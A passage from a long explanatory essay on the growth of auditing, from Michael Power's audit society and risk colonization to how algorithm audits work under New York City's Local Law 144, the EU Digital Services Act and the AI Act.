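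The other is colonization, in which the audit's measures take over the work being audited. In the early 2000s, the government told hospitals in England to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target, because the clock started only when the patient came in. The staff took the target so seriously that they lost sight of its purpose, which was to get sick people treated quickly. A target like this is strictly a form of monitoring, but audits can have the same effect.

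A decoupled audit may need stronger enforcement, while a colonizing one probably needs less, so a reformer who confuses the two will make matters worse. A hospital can also have both problems if its managers base their decisions on the audit figures and its surgeons ignore them. Decoupling is not always bad. If an audit requirement is foolish, the children in a home may be better off when staff fill in the form and then ignore it.

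### Why a failed audit leads to more auditing

Nobody can see the frauds an audit prevented, and a clean report looks the same whether the auditor searched well or badly. People therefore notice audits mainly when they fail. Power observed that even then, people usually blame the particular auditor rather than concluding that auditing cannot do the job. They ask for stricter audits, or for somebody to audit the auditors.

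The collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts for years, fits this pattern. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a board to inspect audit firms. The act also required managers to assess their companies' internal controls over financial reporting, and auditors to report on those controls as well as on the accounts. These requirements gave the surviving firms a large new source of work, even though the accounting profession had failed.

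When a check fails, adding a better one can still be the right response. It seems fair to ask whether the new check would have caught the failure that prompted it. Parts of the Act pass this test. It stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, which removed an obvious reason for Andersen to be lenient. The audit of controls is less convincing. Enron's directors had waived the company's code of ethics so that its finance chief could run partnerships that did business with Enron, and an auditor of controls might well have found that their approval was properly recorded.

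Power also thought that the disappointment suited some people. The public expects auditors to detect fraud, while auditors promise much less, a difference that textbooks call the expectations gap. In Power's account, auditors can charge fees to match the high expectations, and regulators can appear to be in control. Maltby objects that he left out the people the gap harms, such as employees and creditors who might have cut their losses if an auditor had warned them. These people know that audits fail and want better ones.

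### Rules that create risks for the regulator

*A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) begins with regulators, whereas Power began with auditors. It distinguishes societal risks, which threaten people and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the organizations that regulate them. Institutional risks include lawsuits, hostile inquiries and ruined reputations.

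No regulator can prevent every accident. When rules are vague and few people are watching, a regulator's failures may go unnoticed for years. Rothstein, writing in an LSE magazine (2006), gives the example of British slaughterhouses in the early 1990s, where officials failed to enforce the controls on BSE. Clear targets, published reports and regular audits expose such failures. So when governments make regulation more transparent, they increase the institutional risk, even if the danger to the public stays the same.

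Regulators can protect themselves by describing their work in terms of risk. An agency that promises a chemical plant is safe has failed as soon as anyone dies, but one that promises to keep the yearly chance of a death below one in a million may be able to say that a death was within expectations. Rothstein takes this point from Luhmann, Beck's old opponent, who argued that people who speak of risk admit the possibility of failure in advance. Independent agencies particularly need this defence because they cannot rely on an elected minister to take the blame, as civil servants once could.

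Risk colonization is the name that Rothstein and colleagues give to the process by which this way of thinking spreads through regulation. Officials come to treat offenders on probation, psychiatric patients and neglected children as risks to manage, because people increasingly blame the responsible agency when something goes wrong. (The word "colonization" has a different sense here from Power's, in which an audit's measures take over the work.)

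In a hypothetical example of the loop, an agency has 40 inspectors for 2,000 care homes. Each inspector works 200 days a year, for a total of 8,000 days, and each visit takes four days including the report, so every home gets one visit a year.

1. Several residents of one home die of dehydration, eleven months after its last visit. A parliamentary committee asks why nobody came sooner, and the director can only reply that it was not yet the home's turn.
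2. The agency starts to score every home for risk, which takes a day per home. The remaining 6,000 days are enough for 1,500 visits. The 200 homes with the highest scores get four visits a year each, and the other 1,800 share the remaining 700 visits, so that each waits about two and a half years for its turn.
3. Residents die at a home with a low score. The inquiry finds that an inspector had skipped part of the scoring procedure. From now on a colleague has to review each score, which adds a day, and inspectors have to justify their decisions in writing, which adds a day to each visit. Scoring takes 4,000 days, and the other 4,000 are enough for 800 visits. The high-risk homes use up all of them.
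4. The agency asks the other 1,800 homes to assess themselves, and a small team in the office checks that the forms are complete. The managers of the homes now have institutional risks of their own. They record every fall and discourage residents from walking alone.

The second step may have been a good idea. If half of the dangerous homes are among the 200, visiting those four times as often could well save more lives than visiting every home equally often. But by the fourth step, inspectors never enter the other half of the dangerous homes. Each change was a reasonable answer to the latest inquiry, and the director can now defend all her decisions, which she could not do at the start.

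Institutional risk does not always work against the public. The review in the third step would protect residents if it corrected enough scores to be worth 2,000 days, and Rothstein accepts in his LSE article that fear of blame can make regulators' decisions more robust. He also gives examples where the fear had little to do with any danger, such as local councils that took down hanging flower baskets although nobody had had an accident. Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed a category of "societal concerns" for matters such as children's activity centres, which it considered well managed but which could still harm its reputation.

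Rothstein admits that the theory assumes officials have to record and explain every gap. Real regulators often work under much looser scrutiny, so he expects risk colonization to be patchy.

### Rival explanations of the growth

Beck argues that institutions that have lost people's trust keep promising security, and that each new check is part of that promise. Michael Power starts his explanation with the demand for accountability, which became more urgent after governments handed their work to others.

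Followers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault ask how checking makes people governable. In 1992 Nikolas Rose and Peter Miller described practices of calculation as "technologies of government". Before a minister can improve the quality of hospitals, somebody has to decide what quality is, measure it and rank the hospitals by it. The minister may then not need to give many orders, because managers who know their hospital's rank will try to raise it. A political choice also starts to look like a technical matter for experts.

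The anthropologists Shore and Wright (2024) develop this view in *Audit Culture*. They use "audit culture" for settings where the principles and techniques of financial accounting have come to dominate how people organize work and life. They notice that people who do well by the measures often enjoy them. Walmart staff collect points towards an Employee of the Month certificate, and universities count publications to call themselves world-class. Neither fear of disaster nor a minister's need for reports explains that pleasure very well. But Shore and Wright apply the term so broadly that it is hard to say what would count against the idea. They reply that they are describing a family resemblance, and that auditing a company's accounts is very different from auditing a hospital's clinical practice.

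These explanations overlap, and Rothstein and colleagues designed risk colonization partly to combine them. They do lead to different expectations, though.

| Explanation | Where checking should grow most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A renewed promise of security | Where new hazards appear, or alarm about them | Countries with the same hazards and fears check in very different ways |
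| Accountability under new public management | Where governments delegate services but still have to answer for them | Checking grows as fast where nobody has delegated anything |
| A technique of government | Where experts spread ways to measure and compare people | People stop measuring as soon as nobody requires it |
| Risk colonization | Where regulators face more scrutiny and blame | Closely watched agencies do no more to protect themselves than others |

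The most useful evidence so far comes from comparing countries that face similar dangers. Krieger (2013), in *The limits and variety of risk‐based governance*, compared how Germany and England manage floods. Krieger challenges the assumption that governments everywhere can apply the idea of risk in the same way, even though talk of risk appeared to have taken over flood policy across Europe. Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2013), in *Risk and the limits of governance*, also set out to explain why risk-based methods have spread so unevenly across Europe. Early findings from a related project, reported in another LSE magazine article, suggest that the concept of risk is hard to accommodate in Germany's legalistic policy culture.

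This counts against a simple version of Beck's explanation. If alarm were enough to produce risk-based regulation, Germany, where Beck was writing, should have led the way, because people there were at least as alarmed about reactors and chemicals as people in Britain. However, risk-based regulation is only one style of checking, and Germany may do as much checking as Britain by other means. German motorists, for example, take their cars to inspection organizations that began by testing steam boilers in the 1860s.

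To settle the matter, a researcher could list every new audit requirement in several countries and record whether it followed a disaster, a transfer of services to outside bodies, or an inquiry into a regulator. Testing the Foucauldian view would instead mean checking whether people keep measuring themselves after a government drops a requirement. Little research of this kind exists. Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(5)* (2019), a review of the literature, found that scholars had mostly discussed theory and policy rather than practice. On present evidence, it seems likely that alarm helps explain when people demand action, but that a country's institutions do more to determine whether the response is an audit.

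### The case for audit

Power wrote in his 1994 essay that a reduction in auditing had become "literally unthinkable". In 2010, however, British ministers announced that they would abolish the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils. It closed in 2015. Under the system that replaced it, only about 1% of local public bodies published audited accounts for 2022–23 on time, partly because of a shortage of auditors. In 2024 the government proposed creating a Local Audit Office.

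The intervening years are a good argument for audit, because without audited accounts that followed the same rules, residents and lenders found it harder to compare councils or to see which ones were heading for bankruptcy. Power could still cite the eventual outcome in support of his view.

Checking can also make organizations work harder. In 2001 Wales stopped publishing league tables of schools' exam results, while England continued. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth found that Welsh schools then became markedly less effective than similar English ones. They found no effect in the best quarter of schools. League tables are cruder than audits, and critics say they encourage teachers to teach to the test.

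An audit can be more than a ritual, because other people can use its findings, sometimes against the organization that paid for it. Maltby mentions a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that disclosed lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam that made shoes for Nike. The auditors found solvent fumes at up to 177 times the legal limit in parts of the plant. Nike had commissioned the report for its own use, but somebody leaked it to campaigners, who published it. The following year Nike promised to replace the most harmful solvents.

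Maltby's more general complaint is that Power never defined audit, which let him treat very different activities as one thing with one set of faults. The complaint is fair, because some of his "audits" involved an independent party and a published opinion, while others were closer to a manager looking through files. These differences affect the results, as Esther Duflo and colleagues showed in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that the pollution was within the limit. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and measured some of the emissions again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

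### Power's second thoughts

In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power accepts some of the criticism of his work and takes up three weaknesses that critics had raised. His evidence came mainly from Britain. He tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect to be explained, as in a study of the causes of divorce that interviews only divorced couples. He also had not explained the mechanism that makes auditing persist.

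The British bias does not mean that the growth was only British. Troupin, Put and colleagues (2010), writing from Leuven in Belgium, also found in *Public audit systems* that these systems were growing. They sorted the academic literature into six strands, which disagree about how to judge the growth and what to do about it. The sampling problem is more serious, because we cannot tell what causes growth without comparing cases of growth with places where auditing stayed the same or shrank.

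Power argues that checking spreads through the audit trail. British universities now have to report on the social and economic impact of their research. A historian whose work has helped a museum might therefore ask the curator for a letter saying so. For her next project she might arrange the letter at the start, and her department might turn it into a template. New colleagues would then learn to think of impact as what such letters prove. The exercise could continue even if none of them believed in it. In Power's model, people who repeatedly produce such records come to treat them as facts about performance, even if they know how much the records leave out, and they carry the habit into new areas.

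Power is less gloomy than he was in 1994 and no longer thinks the effect has to be harmful. An organization easily neglects a value that leaves no record. The cost of caring for a patient, for instance, was only an idea among health economists until accountants gave hospitals a way to calculate it. Power now writes of a trade-off between the benefits and risks of accounting for values.

Government auditors read him too. LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance* quotes Jeremy Lonsdale, a director at the National Audit Office, who said that several ideas from the book, which describes the growth of auditing, had shaped official discussions of how to audit central government. This suggests that critics of an audit system can change it.

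### When software checks software

With digital records, a program can compare all million payments in the invoice example with the orders and deliveries in a few minutes, so the auditor no longer has to rely on 60 signatures. Power (2026), in *Auditability in the digital age*, acknowledges that efficiency may improve considerably. He also thinks auditors have little choice, because they can hardly examine organizations full of algorithms without using algorithms themselves.

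Power worries about where audit evidence comes from. If the auditor's program runs as an app on the company's own system, it can check only what that system contains. A dishonest manager can enter a false order, delivery and invoice that match perfectly. An auditor who telephones the supplier might still catch him. Power fears that auditors will lose the skill and habit of making such calls, and will end up looking after analytical models they do not understand. He presents these ideas as provocations and asks researchers to study whether any of this is happening. The worry about evidence also applies to legally required audits of hiring software, if the auditor has to work from records that the vendor or employer supplies.

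*Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (Power, 2022) argued that the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance were blurring. For example, the log of a warehouse worker's pauses can go into a productivity report, a theft investigation and a disciplinary file. Such monitoring systems keep records about each person, whereas an auditor in the 1990s mostly needed the organization to keep records about its work.

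### The governance inversion hypothesis

Decoupling wastes time but otherwise leaves an organization no worse at its work. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, suggests that rules for AI could do more damage. He distinguishes formal governance, such as committees, policies and reports, from an organization's actual ability to change or stop its AI systems. He expects formal governance to grow and this ability to shrink as regulation increases and AI becomes more complex.

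He describes four ways this could happen. A bank with an automated lending system can illustrate them. The bank divides authority among its lawyers, engineers, compliance staff and data managers until none can settle a question alone. It sets up an ethics committee that has no veto. It relies on an outside vendor that can update the model without the bank fully knowing what has changed. And when the model starts rejecting people who should get loans, everyone with a say waits for someone else to approve shutting it down.

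Frimpong distinguishes his claim from Power's later work on risk management. Power argued that organizations can multiply their risk procedures without becoming any less uncertain about the dangers, whereas Frimpong thinks the procedures disperse authority.

Frimpong's paper presents an argument but no data of its own. He says he is building a theory, and he offers six propositions for other researchers to test, with signs to look for such as unclear veto powers and slow decisions during incidents. He does not claim that inversion happens everywhere, and he does not oppose regulation.

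There are good reasons to doubt the causal claim. A bank may rent its model because that is cheaper than building one, and would lose some control even without regulation. Banks with the most complicated AI probably also have the most committees, so a survey could find many committees and weak control at the same banks even if neither caused the other. Some rules are also meant to strengthen control. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, which is close to what Frimpong recommends.

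A regulator could test the hypothesis with a drill, much like a fire drill. It would tell a company that one of its systems had a serious fault and time how long it took for someone with the authority to switch the system off. The regulator would repeat the drill after new rules took effect. If companies under those rules had slowed down more than similar companies elsewhere, the result would support Frimpong's hypothesis. The drill would measure only whether a company could stop a system, not whether it wanted to. The Australian government, for example, would probably have done well in it, because it could have switched off Robodebt at any time.

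## What happened when algorithm audits became a legal duty

The laws that now mandate algorithm audits do not require drills of this kind. New York City makes employers publish statistics about their hiring software. The European Union makes the largest online platforms hire an auditor every year, and will make providers of high-risk AI systems show that they followed its rules. These laws differ in who sets the criteria, who chooses and pays the auditor, what the public can see, and what happens after a bad result.

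### What auditors look at, and who they are

An auditor can examine what a system produces or how its provider manages it. To audit the outputs of a system that ranks job applicants, she could compare the scores of several thousand men and women, or submit invented CVs that differ only in the name. To audit the management process, she would read the design documents, ask who approves changes to the model and check whether anyone followed up last year's complaints. Testing outputs can reveal a bias that nobody intended, but the findings may no longer apply if the provider updates the system a month later. Auditing the management process also gives some evidence about future versions, but it has the weakness Power found in quality standards, since a company can keep perfect records of a bad product.

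A company can check its own system, pay someone else to do it, or find that an outsider has done it uninvited. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is critical of the technology industry, calls these first-, second- and third-party audits. The terms are confusing because lawmakers also say "third party" when they mean an auditor whom the company pays. (A company that checks only itself has not been through an audit at all in the sense used so far, because nobody independent took part.)

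Uninvited outsiders have done some of the best-known audits. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for classifying people in photographs as men or women. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, but about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time. Anyone with a set of photographs could have run that test. Hiring software is harder to test from outside because the employer holds the applicants' scores. This is a good reason for a law that makes employers disclose the scores.

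### New York City's hiring law

With Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, entitles the applicant to one.

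The auditor uses the city's formula to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, but does not have to look at age or disability. Cen and Alur (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024) point out that the rules leave much of the rest to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome.

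The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool that scores 0.30 as long as it publishes the figure. Federal discrimination law still applies, but a different agency enforces it. The city council was relying on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid employers with bad figures, employers to ask vendors for fairer tools, and vendors to compete to supply them.

Some tools score each applicant and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large gap. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, that both groups' scores follow a bell curve, and that the men's average is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 540 men and 460 women score above the median, so the ratio is 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, about 60 men and 40 women get interviews, a ratio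 of 0.67. The published audit reports the ratio of 0.85, even though the ratio among the applicants interviewed is 0.67.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the documents the law requires. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

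Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

Nobody can conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software and does not have to tell anyone what it decided. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Coverage therefore depends on how managers say they use the software, so two employers could rent the same program and only one of them would need an audit.

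Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer that has posted no report might not use such a tool, or might believe the law does not apply to it. It might also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result, or keeping the report on a page that is hard to find. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour. Nobody knows whether its applicants are better off, because no law requires employers to publish how fairly their human recruiters choose.

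For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked in or around the New York regime, many of them auditors. They concluded that industry lobbying had helped narrow the law's definition of the tools it covers, until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also told them that it was hard to get data from employers and vendors. The city has no power over vendors elsewhere, so the law puts the duty on employers, who often cannot inspect the software they rent.

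An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to publish it. At $1,500 a day, the fines for a year without a report come to at most $547,500, if the city counts one violation a day. A published ratio of 0.60 could help rejected applicants win a much larger sum. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues could not establish why, and the employer did not reply to them.

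### What the published audits say

Among the reports that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure that sounds much worse, but it counts audits instead of individual ratios. Of the 116 audits the researchers could find up to November 2024, published in 44 reports, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.80.

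These findings are compatible. The 386 ratios came from 13 different reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios were low and fell at random, the chance that a report contained at least one of them would be

1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

About 98% of the ratios passed, but half the reports contained a warning sign, so an employers' association and a union could truthfully describe the results very differently. Some of those warning signs are probably chance results for small groups. Neither figure covers unpublished audits.

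Missing data make the ratios less certain than they look. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left these people out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 55% of white applicants and 100 of the 200 people known to be Black, for a ratio of 0.91. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 100 out of 300 and the ratio would be 0.61. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.21.

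Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that gave the necessary numbers, and 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They admit that this figure rests on an extreme assumption, since the applicants who did not state their race are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants were distributed like everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Employers could narrow the range by publishing how many of these applicants the tool selected, which they should be able to look up.

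Other audits had little to do with the employer's applicants. The rules allow auditors to use test data when there are too few real records, and some audits used randomly generated scores, which don't favor any group, whatever the tool does. Auditors may also pool the records of several employers. Reports on the vendor HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Burlington and Citizens appeared to share some of the same analyses, so someone JetBlue rejected could not tell from its report how the tool had treated JetBlue's applicants.

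The market for these audits is small. Eleven auditors were active, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it failed a tool. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their firm, Eticas.ai, developed to automate part of the work. They have an interest in selling more thorough audits, but their concerns about data reliability and about which groups the audits cover match those of the academic critics.

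### The city's own checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, waited for complaints, but applicants cannot complain about a tool if they do not know it scored them. In June 2025 Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, told the City Council that her department enforces Local Law 144 (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Gerchick and colleagues, whose paper came out the same month, knew of no enforcement action.

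The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the department's first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% never reached the department. Officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

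The audit of the officials who check the audits was worth doing, though it may seem an exaggerated example of what Power described. The Comptroller's staff repeated the department's work instead of asking whether it had a procedure, and the department agreed to most of their recommendations. These include asking companies to demonstrate their tools, which could reveal some uses that employers have decided not to count.

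Enforcement may now become stricter. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in 2026 with more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's alert, lists algorithmic decisions among his priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But stricter enforcement cannot stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.30, because Local Law 144 allows it.

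### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an auditor every year to report on whether they met their duties under the Act. Some of these duties are precise, such as keeping a searchable archive of the advertisements they have shown, but others are vague, such as "diligently" identifying and assessing systemic risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health. Facebook has to hire an auditor under the Act, but Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm auditing firms, said in 2021 that she would never agree to audit it because its harms were too diffuse for any audit template.

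Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, examined the detailed rules that the European Commission had adopted for these audits. The platform drafts the benchmarks for its own audit, and an auditor who thinks they could be better can still give a "positive with comments" opinion. An auditor may also leave out part of the audit if the report explains why that part could not be audited. The three legal scholars feared that auditors would use this exception to avoid the social questions, which are the hardest to answer and may matter most.

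The platform also chooses and pays the auditor. The DSA has stricter independence rules than New York's law and bars fees that depend on the result. But the Commission added a sentence to the final rules clarifying that a firm may audit a platform's algorithms even if it already audits the platform's accounts. Terzis and colleagues read this as an invitation to the "Big Four" accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and asked whether such a firm would hesitate to give Google or Meta a bad report.

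Terzis and colleagues worried even more about method. Accountants sell a standardized service, so different teams should reach the same conclusion from the same books. The DSA requires them to provide "reasonable assurance", a term from financial audit that means high but not absolute confidence. Booking.com objected that other industries generally reserve this standard for highly quantitative subjects. A researcher who wants to know whether a video feed harms teenagers may have to invent a method, interview users and argue about the findings. An accounting firm that must sign an opinion on a deadline would rather check whether the platform has a written procedure for assessing that harm. Terzis and colleagues expected the second kind of audit to become normal if the Big Four dominated the market.

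The platforms published their first reports in November 2024. Large accounting firms had done most of the audits, although X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors in New York. Many reports ended in a negative overall opinion, because a negative conclusion on a single duty is enough to make the whole opinion negative. The auditors generally found that platforms had met most of their duties. These negative opinions still count against the fear that accountants would not dare to criticize large clients.

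The fear about audit methods has proved more accurate. When a duty was vague, auditors mostly relied on the platform's own definitions and checked whether it had a process and followed it. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on the most serious disputes, which the Commission was already investigating.

If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. It may reject them if it gives reasons. The public can read the audit report and the platform's reply, with confidential parts removed, and the contract between platform and auditor must be attached. This is much more than New York's applicants get. Because the audits are annual, a journalist can also check whether a platform kept last year's promises.

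Under these rules, only the Commission can fine the largest platforms, by up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. It issued its first fine in December 2025, charging X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, four months before the first audit reports appeared. The audits therefore did not start the case, though they may help the Commission in later ones. All three violations concerned fairly specific duties, and the Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content.

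### Providers that assess themselves

The EU's AI Act takes its method from the law on toys and machinery. Before a company sells a high-risk AI system, it has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the legal requirements. The company has to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, test for accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product, which is also used on household goods such as kettles.

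In seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring, education and policing, the provider carries out this assessment itself. In the eighth, biometrics, such as face recognition, the provider needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the official European standards, in which case it may assess itself. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require an outside body.

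A vendor of hiring software will therefore have to check a great deal in the EU, but by itself, whereas in New York an independent auditor checks very little. Self-assessment is defensible where the provider knows its product far better than an outsider could and authorities may inspect it later. EU authorities will be able to demand the technical file, order the company to withdraw the system, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). But unless someone complains or the authorities inspect, only the provider's employees will know about a bad result.

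The public will see less than it does under the DSA. Providers have to enter most high-risk systems in an EU database, with the declaration and the instructions for use, but the technical file remains private. A provider may decide that its tool in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because the tool only does preparatory work, but it then has to document its reasons and register the tool. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement, but the European Parliament and the member states kept it. Researchers will therefore be able to count the companies that claim this exemption, which the Cornell students could not do in New York.

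As of December 2026, the duties on high-risk systems do not apply. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards were late, so an amending law known as the digital omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Companies must already obey the bans on practices such as social scoring and tell people when they are talking to a machine, and developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Private companies can keep using most high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates without any conformity assessment, unless the design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to sell early and then avoid major design changes.

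| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act, listed high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | The city sets a formula but no pass mark | The Act sets the duties and the platform drafts the benchmarks | The Act sets requirements and standards bodies add the detail |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The employer | The platform | Usually there is no outside auditor |
| What does the public see? | A summary on the employer's website | The report and the platform's reply, with parts removed | A database entry and a declaration |
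| What follows a bad result? | Nothing, once the employer has published it | A reply within a month, and possibly a fine | The provider must fix the system before selling it |

### Audit-washing

An audit can make things worse if people trust it more than it deserves. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu (2022), in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, use "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company is complying with norms and laws. One of their examples is Google, which had to submit outside assessments of its privacy programme under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. An assessment that measured Google against the company's own goals suggested perfect compliance during a period when Google lost several court rulings, some of which suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

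Goodman and Tréhu's main case study is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their 89-page final report in 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions about Donald Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them. Goodman and Tréhu doubt that an audit can be a success if its most concrete outcome is a vague promise. Their complaint about the audit's consequences is fair, but the report was not reassuring, so it seems wrong to call it washing.

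The word is best kept for cases where the auditor was unable or unwilling to find the fault and the company uses the audit to reassure people. Some of the New York audits meet both conditions. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently did not report how many applicants were in each group. But most of the employers in the Cornell sample had no audit to promote and said nothing, and better auditing standards would not change that. Requiring employers to register every tool, including those they consider exempt, would do more.

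The charge that audits give false reassurance does not fit DSA audits as a whole, because platforms will find it hard to advertise a negative opinion. It fits audits of the DSA's vague duties better. A positive conclusion on a platform's risk assessment may mean only that the platform followed its procedure, yet parents could take it to mean that the video feed is safe for their children. The charge cannot be tested against the AI Act before December 2027. The CE mark will deserve watching, because many buyers will probably assume it means that an outside body has approved the product.

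The AI Now Institute argues, more fundamentally, that audits suit the technology industry because large companies can absorb the cost of the paperwork while debate moves away from whether a system should exist at all. The AI Act bans some uses and requires checks on others, which suggests that lawmakers can require audits and still address that question. But the institute is right that an audit seldom raises it. For example, an auditor who calculates impact ratios for a video-interview tool will not report that employers shouldn't score people's faces.

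### Whether algorithm audits can grow up

Defenders of algorithm audits can reply that financial audits were once weak too. Britain required companies to have their accounts audited in 1844, but the auditors were often shareholders with no training. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856 and did not restore it for companies in general until 1900. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors, Price Waterhouse, had examined the paperwork for stock in warehouses that did not exist. They had not gone to see the stock, and professional standards at the time did not require them to.

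The American accounting profession changed its standards the following year, and auditors began observing inventory as a normal procedure. In 1933, Congress had already made accountants liable to investors who lost money on shares sold with false accounts the accountants had certified. After Enron, it created a public board to inspect audit firms. Auditors who sign off company accounts today therefore have to follow professional standards, can be sued and are subject to inspection.

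New York's algorithm auditors have almost none of this. Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement even about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and no body exists to judge malpractice. Local Law 144 penalizes employers, so an auditor who tests a tool with random numbers risks little beyond embarrassment. The EU has gone further by requiring platform auditors to be independent and having governments supervise notified bodies, but Terzis and colleagues point out that its transparency rules for financial audit firms do not cover firms that audit only algorithms.

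The history shows that weak audits can improve, which is a good reason not to give up on algorithm audits after three years, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Financial audit improved largely because investors lost money, knew they had lost it and could afford lawyers. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that a program ranked her in the bottom half. Accountants could also count in money, whereas algorithm auditors still disagree about what to measure.

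The experiment with Gujarat's factories suggests that companies should not choose and pay their own auditors, and reformers could make that change without waiting for a scandal as large as McKesson & Robbins. New York could charge employers a fee and assign each an auditor from an approved list. The AI Act already takes the choice away from providers in one small area. When a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, a public authority carries it out.

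## How monitoring people by algorithm creates risks of its own

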